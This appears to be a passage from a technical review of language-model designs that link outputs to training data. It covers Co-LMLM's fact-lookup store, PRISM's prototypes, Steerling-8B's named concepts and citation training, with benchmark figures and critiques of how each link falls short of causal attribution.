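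### Storing free text instead of fixed relations

Many facts don't fit the pattern of entity, relation and value. A sentence that explains why a bridge collapsed, for example, has no obvious relation. In *Co-LMLM*, Feldman, Zhao and colleagues (July 2026) removed this restriction by allowing any stretch of text to be an entry. They had Gemini 3.1 Pro annotate 60,000 documents and used these to train two small models. One marks the facts in the rest of the training text, and the other writes a question that each fact answers. The first model only marks where a fact begins and ends, so the stored text is always an exact copy of the original.

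Co-LMLM also changes how the model asks for a fact. It produces a special marker instead of a query in words, and the hidden state at that marker serves as the query. Training brings this hidden state, *f*, closer to the representation *q* of the matching question by raising

exp(*f* · *q* / *τ*) / (sum of exp(*f* · *q*′ / *τ*) over all questions *q*′ in the batch)

where *τ* is 0.07. If the dot product is 0.8 for the right question and 0.6 for the only other question in the batch, this fraction is already about 95%. The questions are needed only for training. Afterwards, the developers run the model over the marked text and store each fact with the hidden state at its marker. When someone asks who wrote the novel *Smoke*, the model produces a marker, the program finds the closest stored hidden state and inserts "Lisa Unger", and the model repeats the name in its answer.

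Feldman and colleagues compared Co-LMLM with a standard model and a rebuilt version of the earlier LMLM. All the models in the table have 360 million parameters and were trained on the same Wikipedia text. The first three columns are question sets. TriviaQA covers general trivia, PopQA covers little-known subjects, and SimpleQA covers facts chosen to be difficult.

| Model | TriviaQA | PopQA | SimpleQA | T-REx | FactScore |
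|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 7.5 | 16.2 | 0.3 | 46.3 | 10.0 |
| Earlier LMLM, rebuilt | 15.6 | 26.6 | 5.6 | 47.4 | 22.9 |
| Co-LMLM | 31.4 | 46.5 | 21.2 | 47.4 | 34.2 |
| Co-LMLM, lookups disabled | 6.0 | 13.5 | 0.7 | 27.4 | 18.7 |

Co-LMLM did much better than the earlier version on questions and biographies, but no better on T-REx. On articles from Simple English Wikipedia, its perplexity was 10.5, versus 14.0 for the standard model. On five tests of general language understanding, it scored slightly lower than the standard model (40.6 versus 41.8), but the difference disappeared when both models trained on 90 billion tokens of web text.

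This web-trained Co-LMLM scored 21.7 on SimpleQA, about the same as GPT-4o mini and higher than Claude Sonnet 4.5. But SimpleQA is meant to measure what a model remembers, and Co-LMLM looks the answers up. A better comparison is with RAG, where the standard web-trained model is given four Wikipedia passages in its prompt. With RAG, the standard model beat Co-LMLM on TriviaQA (42.5 against 36.9) and T-REx (86.4 against 54.5) but did worse on PopQA (33.9 against 50.6) and SimpleQA (15.3 against 21.7). Accuracy alone is therefore not a strong reason to prefer Co-LMLM, whose main advantage is that fewer facts should end up in its weights.

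### How much still enters the weights

Both groups tested this by switching off the lookups. Co-LMLM then fell slightly below the standard model on PopQA, which suggests that its weights hold few facts about little-known subjects. On T-REx, it still completed 27.4% of the statements, almost three fifths of the standard model's score. The earlier LMLM kept almost three quarters.

Some of these completions are probably guesses. In one T-REx statement, Jaideep Sahni is "an Indian …", and the expected word is "actor", which a model could guess without training on any text about him. Neither paper includes a model trained without the facts in question, so we can't separate guesses from memory. On the biographies, Co-LMLM without lookups scored nearly twice as high as the standard model, which is also puzzling. It may write vaguer biographies that contain fewer false claims, or some of the facts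 may be stored in its weights. Low scores don't show that the facts are missing from the weights, because the model was never trained to write without lookups and its weights may hold more facts than it produces.

Zhao and colleagues also measured this more directly by tracking how well the model could predict the values in the lookups while it trained on TOFU. The loss on these values fell quickly with ordinary training but stayed high when they left the values out of the training loss. Marked facts therefore seem to stay mostly outside the weights, although Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that some knowledge remains in them.

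Some facts also go unmarked. Feldman and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 check the annotations in excerpts from 25 Wikipedia articles, and it found that their annotators had missed 19 of 723 facts, or 2.6%. If this rate holds for all of the roughly 240 million entries from the Wikipedia collection, the model trained on roughly 6 million unmarked statements of fact. In about 2% of the annotations, the question itself also revealed a fact. One question asked which position a scientist had held before becoming a reader, although the article doesn't mention his promotion to reader until later.

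Even perfect marking wouldn't keep every fact out of the weights, because models can apparently also learn facts from sentences that don't state them, as Sindlinger and colleagues found. An annotator can mark the name in "The capital of France is Paris", but the model can also learn this fact from sentences about ministries and embassies in Paris.

Skills can't be stored as entries. A model learns to write a sonnet or solve an equation from patterns across many documents, and no single passage contains the skill. The weights also determine when the model looks something up and what it retrieves. Feldman and colleagues examined the web-trained Co-LMLM's answers to 100 PopQA questions and found that 45 were wrong. In 32 cases the lookups returned the wrong text, in 12 the model never looked up the answer, and in one it failed to use the right text. When asked who directed the film *The Photo*,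 for example, it retrieved the name of a cinematographer and then facts about a photographic magazine. We could find the documents those entries came from, but that wouldn't explain why the model retrieved the entries.

### What an entry shows about its source

A reader can trace an entry to its source only if the developers recorded that source. Zhao and colleagues describe each entry as an entity, a relation and a value, and do not mention the article it came from. Feldman and colleagues link each entry to its source document, so if a publisher withdraws its articles, a developer can delete all the entries linked to them.

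Deleting a fact is harder, because other documents may state it too. Co-LMLM stores a separate entry each time the annotator marks a fact, so a store built from web text probably has many entries that name Canberra as Australia's capital. The program inserts the closest one. If a developer deletes that entry, the next closest will probably give the same answer. By the usual contributive test, the first document then made no difference, even though the program took the name from it. The link is good enough for a citation but would be a poor basis for royalties, because the choice between documents that state the same fact is nearly arbitrary.

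The text after a lookup may also come from somewhere other than the database. In one of Zhao and colleagues' sample biographies, the model looks up which club Itakura joined and receives "Kawasaki Frontale", but then immediately writes "July 30, 2015". The database didn't supply this date, but a reader who saw the lookup beside it might assume it did. A simple program could catch such cases by checking whether the text repeats the retrieved value.

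### What lookups cost

Each lookup in Co-LMLM adds one model step, which takes about 2.2 milliseconds. A variant that writes its question in words takes about 29 milliseconds per lookup. Neither figure includes the search time. The inserted text also makes the context longer.

The store needs far more memory than the model. Feldman and colleagues' largest store has 2.2 billion entries, drawn from Wikipedia and web text. They compressed each stored hidden state to about 96 bytes, but the total is still about 210 gigabytes. The weights of a 360-million-parameter model take up less than one gigabyte. A smaller store doesn't always work, since Co-LMLM did poorly on web text when it had only the Wikipedia entries.

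Fine-tuning creates a further difficulty. It changes the hidden states the model produces, but the stored ones come from the earlier version, so the model's queries may no longer match the right entries. Feldman and colleagues leave this problem to future work. Developers fine-tune every commercial chatbot, often repeatedly, so they would have to rebuild the index each time or find a way to keep the old one usable.

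## Can a model be built to show the training examples behind each prediction?

Co-LMLM can link a name it looked up to a document, but the rest of its answer comes from the weights. Other designs keep everything in the weights and change the model's last step so that every predicted token comes with a link to training text. Two models of this kind, PRISM and Steerling-8B, come from Guide Labs, a company that trains interpretable language models. Its co-founder and chief executive, Julius Adebayo, co-wrote both papers, so the company has an interest in the results.

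### Dividing a prediction among prototypes

*Prototype Language Models* (Ley, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes PRISM, a model that is an ordinary transformer up to its final hidden state. PRISM then compares this state with learned vectors called prototypes, each of which stands for a group of similar training contexts. The largest version has 16,384 prototypes and uses at most 32 for each token.

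Let *z* be the final hidden state, *p*ᵢ a prototype and *W* the matrix that turns hidden states into logits. The activation *a*ᵢ is the cosine of the angle between *z* and *p*ᵢ. The model sets it to zero if it is negative or not among the highest. Then

remainder *r* = *z* − (sum of *a*ᵢ *p*ᵢ)

logits = *W z* = *W r* + (sum of *a*ᵢ × *W p*ᵢ)

*W p*ᵢ is a fixed list of the prototype's effects on every token in the vocabulary. Each logit is therefore the sum of the contributions from the active prototypes and the remainder.

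Suppose, as an invented example, that the hidden state after "Australia's capital is" has only two numbers, *z* = (4, 3). Prototype 1, (4, 0), stands for contexts about seats of government, and prototype 2, (0, 4), stands for contexts about large Australian cities. Their activations are 0.8 and 0.6, so they contribute (3.2, 0) and (0, 2.4), leaving a remainder of (0.8, 0.6). If the rows of *W* are (1, 0.5) for "Canberra" and (0.5, 1) for "Sydney", the logits divide as follows.

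| Part of the hidden state | "Canberra" | "Sydney" |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype 1 (seats of government) | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| Prototype 2 (large cities) | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| Remainder | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Logit | 5.5 | 5.0 |

Without prototype 1, "Sydney" would win by 3.4 to 2.3.

The division is always exact because the remainder is defined as whatever the prototypes leave out. Even random vectors would give an exact division, and dividing the logits doesn't change them. The explanation is therefore useful only if the remainder is small and the prototypes resemble real training contexts. Ley and colleagues add training losses to achieve both.

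### What the additional losses do

The reconstruction loss is the squared length of the remainder, which is 0.8² + 0.6² = 1 in the example. Reducing it makes the prototypes account for more of the hidden state. Two clustering losses tie the prototypes to the training data. One pulls each prototype towards the most similar hidden state in the current batch of training text, and the other pulls each hidden state towards its most similar prototype. These losses also train the rest of the transformer to arrange its hidden states in groups.

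Ley and colleagues tested the clustering losses on models with 124 million parameters, trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. Adding the losses raised the average similarity between a prototype and the closest real context from 0.18 to 0.99, where 1 is a perfect match. The ordinary loss barely rose, from 1.244 to 1.251. The prototypes also became more specific. In a sentence about a "yummy cake", the prototype that contributed most had favoured words such as "tiger", "gorilla" and "child". After training with clustering, it favoured "cake", "pastry" and "batter".

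Removing the prototypes' contributions from the finished model raised its loss by 8.1, while removing the remainder raised it by 0.64. The model therefore depends much more on the prototypes. But the remainder also matters, because an increase of 0.64 cuts the typical probability of the correct token almost in half.

Adding prototypes to a finished model worked much less well, with an average similarity to real contexts of 0.47 at best. In these tests, Ley and colleagues kept the transformer's layers fixed and trained only the output layer, the prototypes and sometimes a small adapter. More extensive fine-tuning might do better, but for now a developer who wants well-grounded prototypes has to train the model from scratch.

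### Why clustering makes influence easier to estimate

To rank individual training examples, Ley and colleagues apply the influence formula to the prototypes alone and treat all other weights as fixed. The gradients then describe how the losses change when the prototypes move. As in other influence methods, the difficult part is inverting the Hessian, *H*. If two prototypes are often active together, moving one changes the best position for the other, so the inversion can't treat them separately.

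Ley and colleagues prove that the curvature of the reconstruction and clustering losses has two parts:

*H* = (a term for how often each pair of prototypes is active together) + (a separate block for each prototype)

The reconstruction loss produces the first part and the clustering losses produce the second. Stronger clustering makes the separate blocks larger, so the links between prototypes matter less. Suppose there are two prototypes, each described by a single number, and *H* has the rows (1, 0.9) and (0.9, 1). Clustering adds 2 to each diagonal entry, giving (3, 0.9) and (0.9, 3). The table shows *H*⁻¹ times a gradient of (1, 0), first computed exactly and then with the links between prototypes ignored.

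| | Exact result | Links ignored |
|---|---|---|
| Without clustering | (5.26, −4.74) | (1, 0) |
| With clustering | (0.37, −0.11) | (0.33, 0) |

The shortcut is useless in the first row and reasonable in the second. Clustering has an effect similar to damping, but it is part of training and adds a different amount for each prototype.

In a TinyStories model with 4,096 prototypes, the strongest clustering lowered the condition number of the matrix of links from 62 million to 456. The condition number measures how much inverting a matrix can magnify errors. However, the proof assumes that the same prototypes stay active when they move slightly, and it doesn't include the curvature of the ordinary next-token loss.

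The design also lets a program do most of the work in advance. A training token has no direct effect on inactive prototypes. For an active one, the gradient of its next-token loss is

*a*ᵢ × (average row of *W* for the tokens the prototypes predicted − row of *W* for the actual token)

So the program needs to store only the active prototypes, their activations, the actual token, a short summary of the prediction, and a few statistics for the clustering losses. When someone asks about an output, the program combines these records with the query gradient instead of running the model over the training text again.

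### What the speed test measured

For a 124-million-parameter model trained on TinyStories, scoring with PRISM's stored records was 470 times faster per query than EK-FAC on the same graphics processor. Without the records, PRISM's method was only about twice as fast as EK-FAC. Nearly all of the gain therefore comes from processing the training text beforehand, which the time per query doesn't include.

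The records also take up a lot of space. If a model has 32 active prototypes per token and each needs four bytes, the records for OLMo's 4.6 trillion training tokens would fill almost 600 terabytes. That is about twice the estimate for a nearest-neighbour store of the same text.

The fastest version uses the stored records and ignores the links between prototypes. It kept about 80% of the training sequences that the full calculation placed in the top 5%. This comparison is between two versions of PRISM's score, so it shows the shortcut loses little but doesn't show that either version is right.

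PRISM's rankings also overlapped substantially with those of EK-FAC. Ley and colleagues treat EK-FAC as a reference and not as the truth, which is sensible because EK-FAC predicted the results of retraining no better than guessing in Ilyas and Engstrom's fine-tuning experiment. The comparison used only five query texts, with four to eight target tokens in each.

Ley and colleagues report no retraining test. They call further retraining studies an important next step and point out that retraining would also change the layers that decide which prototypes become active. The prototypes make up less than 2% of the weights in the largest model. A document could have most of its influence through the remaining weights, which the score treats as fixed.

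### What PRISM costs in performance

Ley and colleagues trained PRISM and ordinary GPT-style models on 10 billion tokens of text each. The table gives each model's perplexity on new text and its average score on seven standard tests.

| Size and training text | Perplexity, ordinary → PRISM | Average score, ordinary → PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| 124 million, FineWeb-Edu | 21.45 → 23.56 | 44.23 → 42.91 |
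| 350 million, FineWeb-Edu | 17.83 → 20.22 | 46.20 → 44.88 |
| 760 million, FineWeb-Edu | 16.18 → 18.38 | 47.35 → 45.22 |
| 1.6 billion, FineWeb-Edu | 15.24 → 15.96 | 48.89 → 48.95 |
| 1.6 billion, Nemotron | 15.50 → 17.90 | 49.67 → 47.32 |

The better result in the fourth row may come from the run's settings rather than the model's larger size. This later, stronger run had twice as many prototypes, with far fewer of them active at once (32 instead of 256). On the Nemotron collection, which adds code and scientific text, a model of the same size had the largest loss in the table. PRISM caught up with the ordinary model there only after training on 50 billion tokens, compared with the ordinary model's 10 billion. With 20 billion tokens, PRISM's average score fell slightly, to 46.74. We don't know how far ahead the ordinary model would have been if it had also trained on 50 billion tokens.

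The loss on a single test can also be larger than the average loss. At 760 million parameters, PRISM scored 53.2 on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, while the ordinary model scored 62.2.

The first public announcement, a post on the company's website titled *PRISM*, made the drop in performance sound smaller. In it, Ley and Adebayo (2025) reported that the models' validation loss was within 5% of that of ordinary ones. But perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so for the largest model in the post, a loss of 2.84 instead of 2.72 means a perplexity about 12% higher. The extra computation is small, though, since the largest PRISM model trains at 97% of the speed of an ordinary one.

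### A prototype represents millions of contexts

According to the same post, PRISM traces a prediction to the training data in a single forward pass, using as much compute as generating one token. Beforehand, a program goes through training text and saves a short list of the contexts that activate each prototype most strongly. When the model predicts a token, the program looks up the lists for the active prototypes.

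A given prototype therefore always leads to the same passages, whatever the question. The passages may also come from a small part of the corpus, because Ley and Adebayo found close matches by scanning only about 1% of it. The influence scores from the 2026 paper do depend on the question, but calculating them requires going through the records for the training text.

Sharing a prototype is weak evidence that a particular training passage mattered, because prototypes are typically active in many contexts. The largest model had 10 billion training tokens and up to 32 active prototypes for each, so we estimate that its average prototype is active at up to 20 million positions. In a TinyStories model with 1,024 prototypes, 73% of random pairs of tokens shared at least one active prototype.

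The prototypes that Ley and colleagues print show the same problem. One supports predictions of years and is active in the passage "the Great Depression, which lasted until America entered World War II in", where it favours 1945, 1941 and 1944. If the model writes "1941", the prototype shows that the model favoured a year from around the war, but not which page it learned the correct year from. Another prototype completes names that begin with "San" and favours "Francisco", "Diego" and "Antonio". According to Ley and Adebayo, more than half of the prototypes deal with word forms and grammar.

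PRISM also shows only the last step of the calculation. For the question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the prototypes could show that a pattern for state capitals raised the logit for "Austin", but not which earlier step produced "Texas". Ley and colleagues suggest placing prototypes in earlier layers but have not yet done so. They also leave combining the scores for single tokens into scores for documents to future work.

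The prototypes are more useful for changing what a model writes. Ley and colleagues used a keyword filter to find 86 prototypes related to sexual content and suppressed them during generation. Another language model rated the text generated from prompts meant to elicit such content. Its average rating for sexual content fell from 0.67 to 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 2, and its rating for writing quality stayed at about 1. The filter also selected some prototypes for general words about gender.

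They describe this as effectively removing the impact of part of the training data, which overstates the result. Subtracting a prototype's contribution once would cancel it, but they subtracted it five times. A model that had never trained on sexual text would also have different weights in its other layers, and they did not compare against such a model. The experiment shows that the prototypes affect the output, but only retraining can test the link between a prototype and particular training documents.

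### Steerling-8B explains predictions with named concepts

In June 2026, Guide Labs described Steerling-8B, a larger model, with 8 billion parameters, that uses labelled concepts instead of prototypes (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*). It is a diffusion language model, so it learns to restore masked words. It writes text one block at a time and can fill in the tokens within a block in any order.

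A concept layer sits between the transformer and the logits. It writes the hidden state *h* as

*h* = (sum of *k*ᵢ *K*ᵢ) + (sum of *u*ⱼ *U*ⱼ) + *ε*

*K*ᵢ is the direction of a named concept, such as a branch of medicine or a sarcastic tone, and *k*ᵢ, between 0 and 1, is how strongly the concept is active. *U*ⱼ and *u*ⱼ are the directions and strengths for a larger set of unnamed concepts that the model learns on its own. *ε* is the remainder. As in PRISM, each part contributes an exact amount to every logit. If *W*ᵧ is the row of the output matrix for token *y*, concept *i* adds *k*ᵢ(*K*ᵢ · *W*ᵧ) to that token's logit.

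*Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025) describes an earlier version without the remainder, in which only the named and unnamed concepts reach the output. Adding the remainder restores the original hidden state, so information can reach the output without passing through the concepts. To discourage this, the newer training method randomly switches off parts of the remainder.

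To name the concepts, Madsen and colleagues had a language model tag 44 million short passages, then grouped the tags by meaning into about 33,700 concepts. They trained a smaller model, the annotator, to apply these labels to the whole corpus of 1.5 trillion tokens, which they had divided into about 11 billion passages.

A label says only that a concept occurs somewhere in a passage. The training loss therefore uses the probability that it occurs at least once:

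*P*(concept in passage) = 1 − (1 − *k* at token 1) × (1 − *k* at token 2) × …

If the concept's activation is 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7 at three masked tokens, the probability is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.3 = 78%. A strong activation at a single token is enough to match the label, so the model has to learn on its own where in the passage the concept belongs.

The labels are of mixed quality. A language model rated the annotator's labels for relevance on a scale from 1 to 5, and they averaged 2.94. The concept names did better in a small study in which eight people saw words typical of a concept and rated how well different names fit those words. Over 34 concepts, the project's own names averaged 3.98, names written by other people averaged 3.50, and names taken from related but different concepts averaged 2.08 or 2.72.

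Madsen and colleagues trained ordinary and diffusion models with and without the concept layer, varying the training computation by a factor of about 1,000. They report that the layer adds a small penalty that stays constant as computation increases, and that models trained with more computation predicted the labels more accurately and relied less on the remainder. In the company's smaller 2025 experiments, accuracy at detecting concepts had stayed flat as models grew.

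Steerling-8B was trained on 1.35 trillion tokens. Its average benchmark score is within about 10% of the scores of similarly sized open models that used 2 to 16 times as much computation. This suggests that the design is practical, but the models differ in too many ways to tell from the gap how much the concept layer lowers performance.

A concept explains less about training data than a prototype does. If the concept "Australian politics" raised the logit for "Canberra", we know which subject the model associated with the answer, but tens of thousands of documents could carry that label.

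### Similar training text is not the same as a source

Steerling-8B links its output to training documents by searching for training examples that resemble what it has just written. In their definitions, Madsen and colleagues state that by attribution to training data they mean similarity, not causation, and that they do not claim to measure training influence. Readers could easily take the paper's summary to mean that the model finds the text it learned from, because the summary says the model attributes any group of generated tokens to training data, as well as to input words and concepts.

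The definition ranks examples by their similarity in the model's own representation. Madsen and colleagues call this meaningful as long as the scores reflect the model's actual representation, which they say is guaranteed when the same network encodes the text for the search and makes the predictions. However, the vectors in their search index come from the annotator, a separate model built on an existing embedding model. It produced a vector of 1,024 numbers for each of the 11 billion passages while labelling them. The index therefore reflects similarity in the annotator's representation, and Steerling-8B does not use the annotator to generate text.

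This makes the method similar to the embedding searches in the DataDignity benchmark, which often returned articles on the right subject. If a model trained on entirely different data wrote the same sentence, an embedding of that sentence would match the same passages. The matches may help someone who wants to read related training text, but they don't even meet the standard for corroboration, because a similar passage may contradict the answer.

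The search is at least practical for a corpus of this size. Compression reduces each vector from 4,096 bytes to 64, and the index for the pretraining data takes up about 808 gigabytes. Madsen and colleagues tested the search with 1,000 passages taken from the index, and it returned the same passage among the first ten results for 96.8% of them. Compression therefore rarely keeps the search from finding an exact copy, but we can't tell from this test whether the results for a newly written answer had anything to do with that answer.

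### Teaching a model to cite from memory

A model could also learn to name its sources in words. Khalifa and colleagues proposed this in 2024 as source-aware training, and Yukun Huang and colleagues developed the idea in *Cite Pretrain*, first published in June 2025. According to Ley and colleagues, the model learns to link its statements to document identifiers, so that it can cite its training sources without searching for them. In *Cite Pretrain*, the model learns the identifiers during continued pretraining, an additional round of training for a model that already has general knowledge.

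Suppose this additional round includes an atlas with the identifier "Atlas-12". If someone later asks for the capital of Australia, the model might answer "Canberra" and add "Atlas-12". The model predicts the identifier just as it predicts the rest of the answer. Nothing in the calculation requires "Canberra" and "Atlas-12" to come from the same place in the weights, and the model could get the identifier wrong just as it can get a date wrong.

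A model can correctly cite a document that didn't cause its answer. The model probably knew about Canberra before it trained on the atlas, and would give the same answer without it. But if a fact appears in only one document, such as an invented person's birthplace, and the model gets both the fact and the document's identifier right, it almost certainly learned the fact from that document.

A citation accuracy score can't distinguish these cases if it counts as correct every citation to a document that contains the answer. To tell them apart, researchers would need to retrain the model without the cited documents and check whether its answer changes.

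### Why linking to single examples is hard to scale

Provenance networks, proposed in October 2025, aim to link predictions directly to individual training examples. Their main limitation is scale, because any design that gives every training example its own learned vector soon becomes very large. If each of Steerling-8B's 11 billion passages had a vector of 1,600 numbers, the length of the hidden state in the largest PRISM model, the vectors would need about 18 trillion weights. That is more than 10,000 times as many as the PRISM model has. PRISM stays small because millions of contexts share each prototype, but this sharing also means that a prototype can't identify a single document.
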